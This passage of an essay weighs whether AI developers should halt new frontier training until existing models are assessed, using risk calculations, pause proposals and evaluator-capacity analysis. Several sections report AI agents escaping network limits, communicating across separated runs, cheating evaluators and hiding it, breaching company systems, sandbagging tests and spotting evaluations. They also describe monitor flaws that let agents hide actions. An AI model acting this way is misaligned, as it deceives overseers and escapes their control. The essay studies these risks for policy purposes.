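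In this model, the worst policy is to halt progress forever, because even a small danger will eventually lead to disaster if it never ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. That world might be safer than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

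This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation and a much weaker one against a short halt. Stopping for three months adds three months of the present state hazard, which may be small. There is also a difference between stopping all technology and stopping one kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together, and they give an example in which it fails. Let the hazard at time $t$ be

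$$\delta_t = A_t x_t, \qquad x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$$

Here $A_t$ is the level of technology (not model A), and $x_t$ stands for safety measures, which improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as $(1+t)^k$, the hazard is $(1+t)^{k-2}$, and its sum over all future time is finite only if $k$ is less than 1. Raising $k$ from just below 1 to just above it would make catastrophe certain. A halt on frontier training is more like this example than like the return to 1924, because safety researchers could keep working and hospitals could keep improving their defences while B was delayed.

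Suppose instead that the danger comes from progress itself. Each advance is an experiment with its own chance of disaster, and that chance is the same whenever the experiment takes place. Going faster then brings the experiments forward without changing the total danger. A permanent halt avoids the remaining experiments, but a temporary one only postpones them.

Stopping economic growth would nearly eliminate the danger from new inventions, but not the danger from weapons that already exist. A reader's comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a similar model, shows how easily people can confuse the two. The commenter argued that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the danger should first drop nearly to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. But nuclear weapons would still exist, and the chance that someone had used them would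 grow over the thousand years.

Slowing down could reduce step hazard even without new safety knowledge if haste is itself dangerous. Engineers who must finish B in half the time might skip some of the checks. Suppose the monthly step hazard were $k(F)\dot{F}^2$ instead of $k(F)\dot{F}$. After the substitution for $dt$, one factor of $\dot{F}$ would remain:

$$\int_0^1 k(F)\dot{F}\,dF$$

Going half as fast would now halve the total step hazard. Gan admits that a halt could instead raise it, if developers then rush to catch up. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, quotes a passage that allows for this sort of hazard. In that passage, the hazard limits the safest rate of growth, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

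In the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and could easily be high, partly because a richer society is willing to spend more on safety. That may well be true over decades, but it has little bearing on whether the company should spend three months on A first.

### An illustrative calculation for A and B

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Model A carries 0.2 percentage points of catastrophe risk a month. The step to B carries a one-time risk of 1.0 point, and B then carries 0.4 points a month. Each assessment takes three months. For simplicity, training B takes no time, B replaces A immediately, and small risks can be added together.

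Let $r$ be the share of B's risk, both the step and the monthly part, that the company removes by assessing A first. If the testers find nothing that applies to B, $r$ is zero. If they find faults that B would have shared and the company corrects them in B's training, $r$ might be a third or a half.

If a company halts, it uses A for three months while the testers work, then moves to B and uses it for another three months while they assess it. If the company doesn't halt, it moves to B immediately, and the testers switch to B.

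| | Halt first | Start B at once |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | A: 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | Step: 1.0; B: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Months 4 to 6 | Step: 1.0 × (1 − *r*); B: 1.2 × (1 − *r*) | B, already assessed |
| Total until B has been assessed | 0.6 + 2.2 × (1 − *r*) | 2.2 |

Halting first gives the lower total if

$$0.6 + 2.2(1-r) < 2.2$$

which simplifies to $r > 0.6/2.2$, or about 27 percent. This is Gan's comparison with numbers in it: the share removed, times the 2.2 points that lie ahead, must exceed the 0.6 points that come from waiting with A.

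Now count the risk to the end of month six in both cases, and suppose that assessing B halves its monthly risk to 0.2 points, because the company fixes what the testers find. The company that halted has the same total as before, since it finishes assessing B in month six. The company that started at once has used the assessed B for another three months, which adds 0.6 points and brings its total to 2.8. The condition becomes

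$$0.6 + 2.2(1-r) < 2.8$$

and halting first wins at any $r$ above zero.

The results differ because counting until B has been assessed means comparing six months of one policy with three months of the other. The count includes the halting company's time with A but leaves out the other company's later months with B, which in effect treats B as harmless once the testers have finished. Gan's basic calculation similarly leaves out any danger after capability reaches the top of the scale.

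That the six-month threshold is exactly zero is a coincidence of the numbers, because the assessed B happens to be as dangerous per month as the unassessed A. If B's monthly risk after assessment is $b$, the six-month threshold is

$$r > \frac{3(0.2-b)}{2.2}$$

If $b$ is 0.1, halting first is better only if $r$ is at least about 14 percent. If $b$ is 0.3, halting first is better even if assessing A does not help with B, because the company spends fewer months with the more dangerous model.

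Comparing the two policies over the same period seems fairer, since people are exposed to whatever model is in use in month five, whether or not it has been assessed. But a fixed end date can make a halt look safer than it is. If the company that went ahead trains a third model in month six, and the company that halted trains it in month nine, a count to month six includes the third model for only the first company, so the halt appears to have avoided a danger that it only postponed.

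The calculation also changes if A cannot be withdrawn, for example because its weights are public. A then adds 0.2 points of risk a month under both policies, so this risk no longer counts against waiting. Over six months, the total would be 1.2 + 2.2 × (1 − *r*) points with a halt first and 4.0 points if B started at once. Halting first would be 0.6 points better even if *r* were zero. This assumes that A's monthly risk stays the same during the wait, but it might not if post-training enhancements made A more capable.

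Nobody has measured $r$ for a real pair of models. In Gan's scenario, which relies on forecasters' judgments, ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard a month, or about 23 percent in three months. If assessing A reduced B's hazard by that same 23 percent, halting first would be slightly worse in the count that stops when B has been assessed, but better in the count to month six.

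## The argument for halting first, and what a new training run adds to the danger

In the invented example, B added 2.2 points of risk before the testers finished assessing it. If the true figure were close to zero, the company would have little reason to delay B, however much the testers might learn from A. People who want to halt first therefore have to show, among other things, that a new training run is dangerous.

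### The argument in five premises

Applied to frontier AI, the conditions for stopping first give an argument like this:

1. Training new frontier models would add substantial danger while testers are still assessing the existing ones.
2. New models would also make the assessment out of date, or take testers away from it.
3. Staff can assess and repair the existing models without newer ones.
4. A halt would not make the existing models much more dangerous.
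5. The developers who halt do enough of the world's frontier training for the danger to fall.

Therefore, developers should stop new frontier training until staff have assessed the existing systems and repaired what they find.

Either premise 1 or premise 2 could be reason enough to stop, but the argument needs the other three premises to be at least roughly true. It also assumes that the danger avoided outweighs any good B would have done in the meantime. The argument is harder to defend if the halt must last until engineers have repaired A, because the premises would then have to hold beyond the end of testing.

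### What the advocates would stop

None of the best-known proposals has exactly this form. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and research would turn to making existing systems safer and more reliable. The request for research on existing systems is close to halting first, but the letter did not make the end of the halt depend on that research. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer agreed to stop.

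The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is narrower but stricter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. Most models could still go ahead. But several leading companies say that superintelligence is their goal, so signatories might disagree about whether B is a step towards it.

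The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants governments to forbid training any general model "more powerful than GPT-4" unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it has over $10^{12}$ parameters, takes over $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, or is expected by its developer to outperform GPT-4. Frontier models have advanced a long way since the group wrote this. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, could continue. An international agency would have to approve both large training runs and releases. PauseAI adds that model evaluations alone are not enough to rely on. If that is right, passing them would not be enough to justify resuming training.

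In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's figure. Inspectors would monitor somewhat smaller runs. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and a fixed limit would otherwise become weaker every year. People could keep using existing models.

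In September 2026 campaigners called for a moratorium on "frontier AI" (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). This demand is more loosely worded and could cover the use of A as well as the training of B.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". To enforce it, Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, proposes that factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. He and his co-authors estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing AI chips. People could keep using approved models, but a company with only inference-only chips could not repair A by retraining it. The company could still filter A's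 answers or withdraw A.

| Proposal | Does B start on Monday? | What happens to A? | When could training resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | No | Stays in use | After at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Yes, unless B counts as superintelligence | Stays in use | After scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
| PauseAI | No | Needs approval for release | When developers know how to build such models safely and keep them under democratic control |
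| Draft agreement | No | Stays in use | When development no longer risks catastrophe |
| Krueger | No | Stays in use if approved | No date set |

Most of these advocates would wait for a general understanding of how to build safe AI, rather than for fixes to particular models. That could take much longer than assessing A. So they rely heavily on premise 1, because a halt of unknown length is hard to justify unless new training is dangerous in itself.

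### Accidents in training and testing

The danger from B could begin during training. This seems unlikely in pre-training, because the model is only learning to predict its data and normally has no tools to act with. RL is riskier because many copies of the model attempt tasks at once, often with access to programs and networks, and the developer rewards whatever succeeds. If a copy succeeds by getting around a restriction and nobody notices, the developer rewards it for doing so.

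*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises a real case described by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) got past network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations. They communicated between runs that staff had meant to keep separate, and they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

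Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

These incidents show that a model can do harm before its release, as premise 1 requires, but they are weaker evidence for halting training. All four of Anthropic's cases and some of OpenAI's problems arose in evaluations, so stopping training alone would not have prevented them. A company that halts first might have more accidents of this kind for a while, because it would use B's chips to test A. It would have to secure its test environments before expanding the testing. OpenAI's September stop is a better response to these incidents because it covered testing too.

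The halt does prevent the company from testing B. A more capable model would presumably find more ways out of a test environment, and the UN panel concluded that stopping these incidents gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. But if the company later resumes training, the halt will have postponed that test, and will make it safer only if somebody uses the time to build better test environments.

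### Use inside the company

Once the company has trained B, its staff can use it, perhaps months before customers can. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models for research while outsiders could test only the older, public ones.

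Internal use has some safety advantages. The company knows its few users and can switch the model off for all of them at once, and a criminal can't get access just by opening an account. The danger comes from the model's access to the company's own work, where an unnoticed fault could affect code, experiments and the model's successor. Outside researchers, who often find faults in public models, have no chance to find this one.

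A ban on using B internally would remove most of this danger without stopping its training. So internal use is a reason to halt training only if the company can't be trusted to keep B isolated. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because it would have to go without its most useful research tool while rivals used theirs.

### Theft of the weights and spread of the methods

A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets a frontier model without paying to develop it. The risk of theft starts before the training run ends, because developers save copies of the model during training. The new model might also become more dangerous after the theft, because post-training enhancements could add abilities it lacked when the company tested it. This makes it hard to dismiss the new model as only slightly more capable than the existing one.

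However, thieves can already take A, so if B is about as useful to a criminal, a halt achieves little here and the company would do better to spend Monday improving its security. If B could do something much worse, delaying it until the company has better security would help a great deal. Theft is one of the few risks from B that repairs during a halt would directly reduce, even if the testers learned nothing new about A's behaviour.

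Training also produces knowledge about which data, tasks and settings work. Employees carry this knowledge to new jobs, and nobody can take it back. Anthropic itself treats it as hazardous. When outside evaluators reported in November 2026 on how fast the company was progressing, Anthropic removed much of their evidence before publication. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was behind the company's speed "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His statement also mentions commercial sensitivity, and a company would want to keep its methods from competitors even if they were harmless.

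A halt on training runs would only partly stop methods from spreading. Researchers discover many methods in small experiments, and they would have more time for those during a halt. PauseAI therefore suggests limits on publishing new training algorithms, citing the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all recent progress in AI. The danger from spreading methods is a better argument for restricting research, as the draft international agreement would, than for delaying B alone.

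### Models that speed up the next round of research

If B helps the company build its successor faster, starting B on Monday also brings forward the dangers of every later model. The best evidence on this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic is progressing and how much of that speed is due to AI.

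Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for the work free of charge.

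The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Suppose the score rose by $g_0$ points a month before October 2025 and by $g_1$ afterwards. METR estimated that

$$\frac{g_1}{g_0} \approx 1.9$$

with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in a single year. From this and its other evidence, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

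The result depends a good deal on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

Unreleased models also strengthen the evidence that AI progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Todd had been cautious for this reason in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Mythos was one data point and that an unusually large increase in computing power might explain it. With internal models included, the single-jump explanation looks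 much less likely, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

It is harder to say how much of the acceleration came from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's guess as about 80 percent, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. Most of the gain came from AI assisting human researchers rather than doing research alone.

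Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new way of training can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

METR also explains why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look impressive. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and further automation could speed up progress again. Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most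 informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team partly disagreed about the estimates. The finding is good evidence that something has changed at Anthropic, but it only weakly supports any exact multiple and does not cover other companies.

A faster pace matters because it leaves less time for safety research between one model and the next. Suppose a given gain in capability used to take six months and now takes three. At the monthly 8.3 percent in Gan's scenario, the share of later hazard that safety research removes before the gain is complete would fall from

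$$1 - 0.917^6 \approx 41\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.917^3 \approx 23\%$$

This assumes that AI does not help safety researchers. If it doubled their speed too, they would remove 41 percent in the three months, and the company would spend less time exposed to the state hazard. The danger of acceleration depends on whether safety research keeps up, but METR's ratio measures only capability.

Existing models produced this acceleration, so halting B would not return the company's researchers to the pace of 2025. They could keep using A for experiments. The halt would prevent whatever further acceleration B might bring. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, and thought there was a significant risk of even faster progress. But it was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the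 work.

### Whether one more run adds much

A sceptic can accept that all these routes exist and still think that B adds little. Companies train new models so often that each may be only a modest improvement on the last, and criminals can already misuse A. According to WSOC-TV, Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor may soon offer something as capable as B. The company could deal with many of the remaining dangers through narrower measures than a halt, such as securing its test environments, guarding the weights better, and keeping B away from its staff until the tests are done.

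METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also gives the sceptic some support. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. If so, the training runs that produced those models had not added much of this danger, at least while the models remained unchanged.

According to the same review, the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is compatible with a finding of low risk, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes serious. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the November findings that Anthropic had already passed its threshold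 for "dramatic acceleration". A low risk in July is therefore weak evidence about the risk from a model that starts training several months later.

A record of harmless runs can also be weak statistical evidence that B is safe. Suppose that 19 runs in 20 add no danger and the twentieth adds 20 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The average is one point a run, the same as B's step risk in the invented example. Five harmless runs in a row would still happen about 77 percent of the time ($0.95^5$). It would take 59 in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent, and even this assumes that later models are no more dangerous than earlier ones. The sceptic therefore needs direct evidence about B in addition to a good record.

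Testers could gather some of that evidence by giving A and B the same dangerous tasks, with the same tools, and measuring the difference in performance. If B were hardly better than A at hacking or biology, someone who stole or misused B could do little more than A already makes possible. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When two models both solve nearly every task in a test, it is hard to tell from their scores how much their abilities differ.

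Companies could also report their accidents by model and stage of work. The three incidents Anthropic first found amount to about one for every 47,000 transcripts. That figure does not show whether newer models escape more often than older ones, or whether training is more dangerous than testing. If most accidents involved the newest models during RL, the case for halting would be much stronger than if they came from badly built test environments that any recent model could escape.

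The company could measure how much B speeds up research by giving it to randomly chosen teams while others kept A, then comparing their progress after a few months. This would be more informative than asking employees how productive they feel, but it requires training B first. A company that had halted could instead compare A with the model before it, and learn how much the last step had sped up research.

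## Whether assessment can keep up while new models arrive

If the company starts B on Monday, the testers may publish their findings about A after many customers have stopped using it. They may also have to stop testing A halfway through to test B. Premise 2 covers both problems, and how serious they are depends mainly on whether an assessment takes longer than the gap between models.

### How long assessments take

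Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release. They set it tasks over the internet and report what it can do. These tests show little about what the model does inside the company, so in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators internal access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. The evaluators have employee-like access, as in Amodei's later proposal, and usually work in the company's offices.

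The first test took place at Anthropic in March 2026. For three weeks, one evaluator from METR attacked part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his brief was to imagine he was an evil Claude trying to set agents running without getting caught. He found that changing a single setting would mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors would probably never check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

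On 21 July, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face incident, spending six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help.

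The dates in METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its reports, and in the press coverage give a rough idea of how long assessments take.

| Subject | Evaluators' work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Review of documents | 4 weeks after the date of the report |
| Monitoring of agents at Anthropic | One person for 3 weeks | Same month |
| Rogue agents at four companies | 4-week assessment window | 13 weeks after the window opened |
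| Monitoring of agents at OpenAI | Two people for 3 weeks | 13 weeks after the start |
| Speed of research at Anthropic | Equivalent of 2.5 staff for 11 weeks | 12 weeks after the start |

Three months is a fair estimate of the time from the start of a substantial assessment until outsiders can read the result. The evaluators' own work may take less. The OpenAI pilot took three weeks, and its public summary followed ten weeks later. The two researchers could presumably do other things for part of that time.

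But three months is probably too short to learn everything people want to know about A. Each of these assessments dealt with a narrow question, and none covered biological weapons. Repairs take even longer. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this when the summary came out.

### A queue of models

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and about June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

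Suppose one team of evaluators tries to assess every new leader, and each assessment takes three months. In a year,

$$\frac{52 \text{ weeks}}{7 \text{ weeks}} \approx 7.4 \text{ models arrive, and} \quad \frac{12 \text{ months}}{3 \text{ months}} = 4 \text{ leave the queue.}$$

The team falls behind by more than three models a year. If every developer stopped training after the first year, the team would need about nine more months to assess the three remaining models.

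Two teams can barely keep up, since they can assess eight models a year, only about 0.6 more than arrive. If one unexpected model joined the queue, they would need about 20 months to clear the resulting backlog.

A second team shortens the queue of models waiting for assessment, but each assessment still takes as long as before. Suppose a team begins assessing model A the day it takes the lead, and model B overtakes it seven weeks later. When the report on A appears in week 13, B has led for six weeks and its own successor is a week away. Even a hundred teams working in the same way would not reduce this delay. To report on a model while it still leads, evaluators have to finish each assessment sooner, for example by splitting the work among more people.

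Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside each company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The US nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Contracts, vetting and laptops then have to be arranged only once, and the evaluators can check whether a fix worked. Amodei has promised to host such a team. The eleven-week study of Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to a statement by McCandlish that ETV Bharat reprinted.

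The index covers public models from all developers, so a team that works with only one company will usually have more than seven weeks between leading models. But the index leaves out models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's three unreleased ones, and counting those could shorten the interval. The team could also avoid a backlog by always assessing the newest model next, but it would then skip nearly half of the leading models.

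METR lists evaluations of four new models from August 2025 to September 2026, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. At a rate of one new leading model every seven weeks, about eight would have arrived in that time.

### Who would do the work

The companies' own testers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute add capacity that the queue example leaves out. But independent evaluators are scarce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay them.

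So few people assess models that new work easily displaces old work, which is the other half of premise 2. In August 2026, METR was finishing the OpenAI pilot, investigating the Hugging Face incident and starting its study at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to pull staff away from testing models before release, at least until the field grows.

Evaluators also need the companies' cooperation. In its four-company assessment, METR let any company withdraw silently until it had approved the release of its information, and mostly did not contest redactions. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these decisions. Two employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive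 information.

Adding evaluators would therefore help less if they all had to take the company's word for the same things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the first level, which is about the best anyone does now, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

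### Tests that models have outgrown

A larger problem is that some tests no longer work on the newest models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

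| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of other models. That conclusion may well be right, but a trend is poor evidence that a new model has not departed from it, which is the possibility people worry about most.

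A second team with the same tasks would have got the same three answers. METR needs longer and harder tasks, but Epoch AI finds that models tend to outgrow a benchmark within one to three years. For its original set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the leading time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, making the longest tasks four times as long would keep the set useful for about 14 more months, and someone has to write those tasks and measure how long people take to complete them.

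In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a much longer test in which a model may work for weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines of code. About two weeks later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56 percent.

A halt would help evaluators finish building a test before it went out of date, because a test that is hard enough for the strongest existing model stays hard enough until a stronger one arrives. They still couldn't be sure that it would be hard enough for the next model.

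### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluators want to know how a model behaves when nobody is checking, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often, which means that evaluators could miss dangerous abilities before release. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the frequency of the model's remarks about being in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also found that its newer model Astra, when prompted, can deliberately do badly in a test without alerting monitors designed to catch this. The finding does not show whether Astra does so unprompted.

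This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model known as "Hacker-Opus", but the model turned out to be very willing to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

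Access to the training process might solve this problem, whereas more testers asking the same questions would not, because some bad behaviour appears partway through training and is no longer visible in the finished model. Embedded evaluators could test the versions that the company saves during training. If the company did not save these versions of A, a halt will not recover them, and B will be the first model that evaluators can observe during training.

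### Reasons to think that testing can keep up

Evaluators can build on their work on one model when they assess the next. They already have the software, contracts and some idea of where to look, and sometimes they can reuse the conclusion as well. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR judged that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it had studied. In November, it concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an improvement, with no important change in design, access to tools or what training rewarded. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, well within the range it could measure.

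This works as long as each model is only slightly better than the last and tests can confirm that. By June 2026, METR could no longer confirm it with its own tasks, as the Sol results show. Small improvements can also add up to a model very different from the one evaluators first examined, so they have to do a full assessment from time to time.

AI can do part of the testing, and it does this better as models improve. METR and Redwood used AI agents to analyze 1.2 million message-board entries in a few days, more than any human team could have read in that time. But the agents were often unreliable, and people had to check their work. A model that grades another model can also be fooled by it, so the grader needs to be assessed too. Human attention will probably remain the bottleneck for the most important findings, though AI should let each evaluator cover much more.

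A late report on A may also not matter if the company has switched A off, since a flaw in A's safeguards can then no longer hurt anyone. This is a good reason to let the team skip some models, but not open-weight models or older ones that the company keeps selling because they are cheaper.

Finally, evaluators can assess the company instead of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested each company's most capable internal models and asked how staff used and monitored them. It judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than for each release, so new models don't create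 a backlog.

The conclusion still went out of date. The report, published in May, covered February and March, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

### Which findings last

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and they want the finding to expire automatically when one of those assumptions fails, which would happen much sooner for some findings than for others.

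| Finding about A or the company | Does it apply to B? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A can do something dangerous | Very probably, since B is more capable | Training that removes the ability |
| A cannot do it | No | B, or better tools for A |
| Some of A's training tasks reward cheating | Yes, if B trains on them too | Replacing the tasks |
| The monitoring software has a gap | Yes, if the same software monitors B | Closing the gap |
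| The monitoring software caught every attack | Perhaps | Any change to the software, the agents or the attacks |
| Managers ignore safety warnings | Yes | A slow change in how people work |

Findings of faults mostly stay valid longer than reassuring results. A fault remains until somebody fixes it, and B may well inherit it, whereas a reassuring result applies only to the model and set-up that the evaluators examined. Premise 2 is therefore largely true of reassuring results but largely false of faults.

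This supports halting first less than it may seem. Suppose the testers find that A cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. If the company trains B at once, the finding is out of date for the leading model within weeks. If the company waits three months, people can rely on the finding a little longer before B makes it out of date. Findings about monitoring can lapse even during the wait, because the company may keep changing A's tools and permissions.

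The lasting findings are a better reason to wait, because their value depends on when they arrive. If evaluators discover in month two that some training tasks reward cheating, a company that has waited can remove those tasks before B learns from them. A company that started on Monday has already trained B on them, and may find the habit hard to train out. In the earlier calculation, a discovery like this raises *r*, the share of B's risk that assessing A removes. The company could get part of this benefit by having evaluators check the training tasks before training B, which would take less time than assessing all of A.

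## Whether safety work needs newer models, and when a halt buys most

A company that halts has more time for safety work but no newer model to study. This hardly matters for work on A, because testers can attack A's safeguards and engineers can repair A without B. So premise 3 looks true for most of the work. It is much less clear that research on A would make B safer once training resumes. Advocates who want to wait until people know how to build safe AI assume that it would, and so does anyone who expects a high *r*, the share of B's risk that assessing A removes.

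### Research confined to weaker models

In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a halt would make alignment research worse. People rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so researchers have to watch how a model behaves, correct it and try again. During a halt they could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, and Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 quite well.

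Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no model with anything like general ability. They mostly worked on theory, and she thinks that little of it proved useful and some of it misled people. Work on real language models produced reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers according to written principles. These methods can also make models more capable. She concluded that alignment research might not do well during a pause in capability research.

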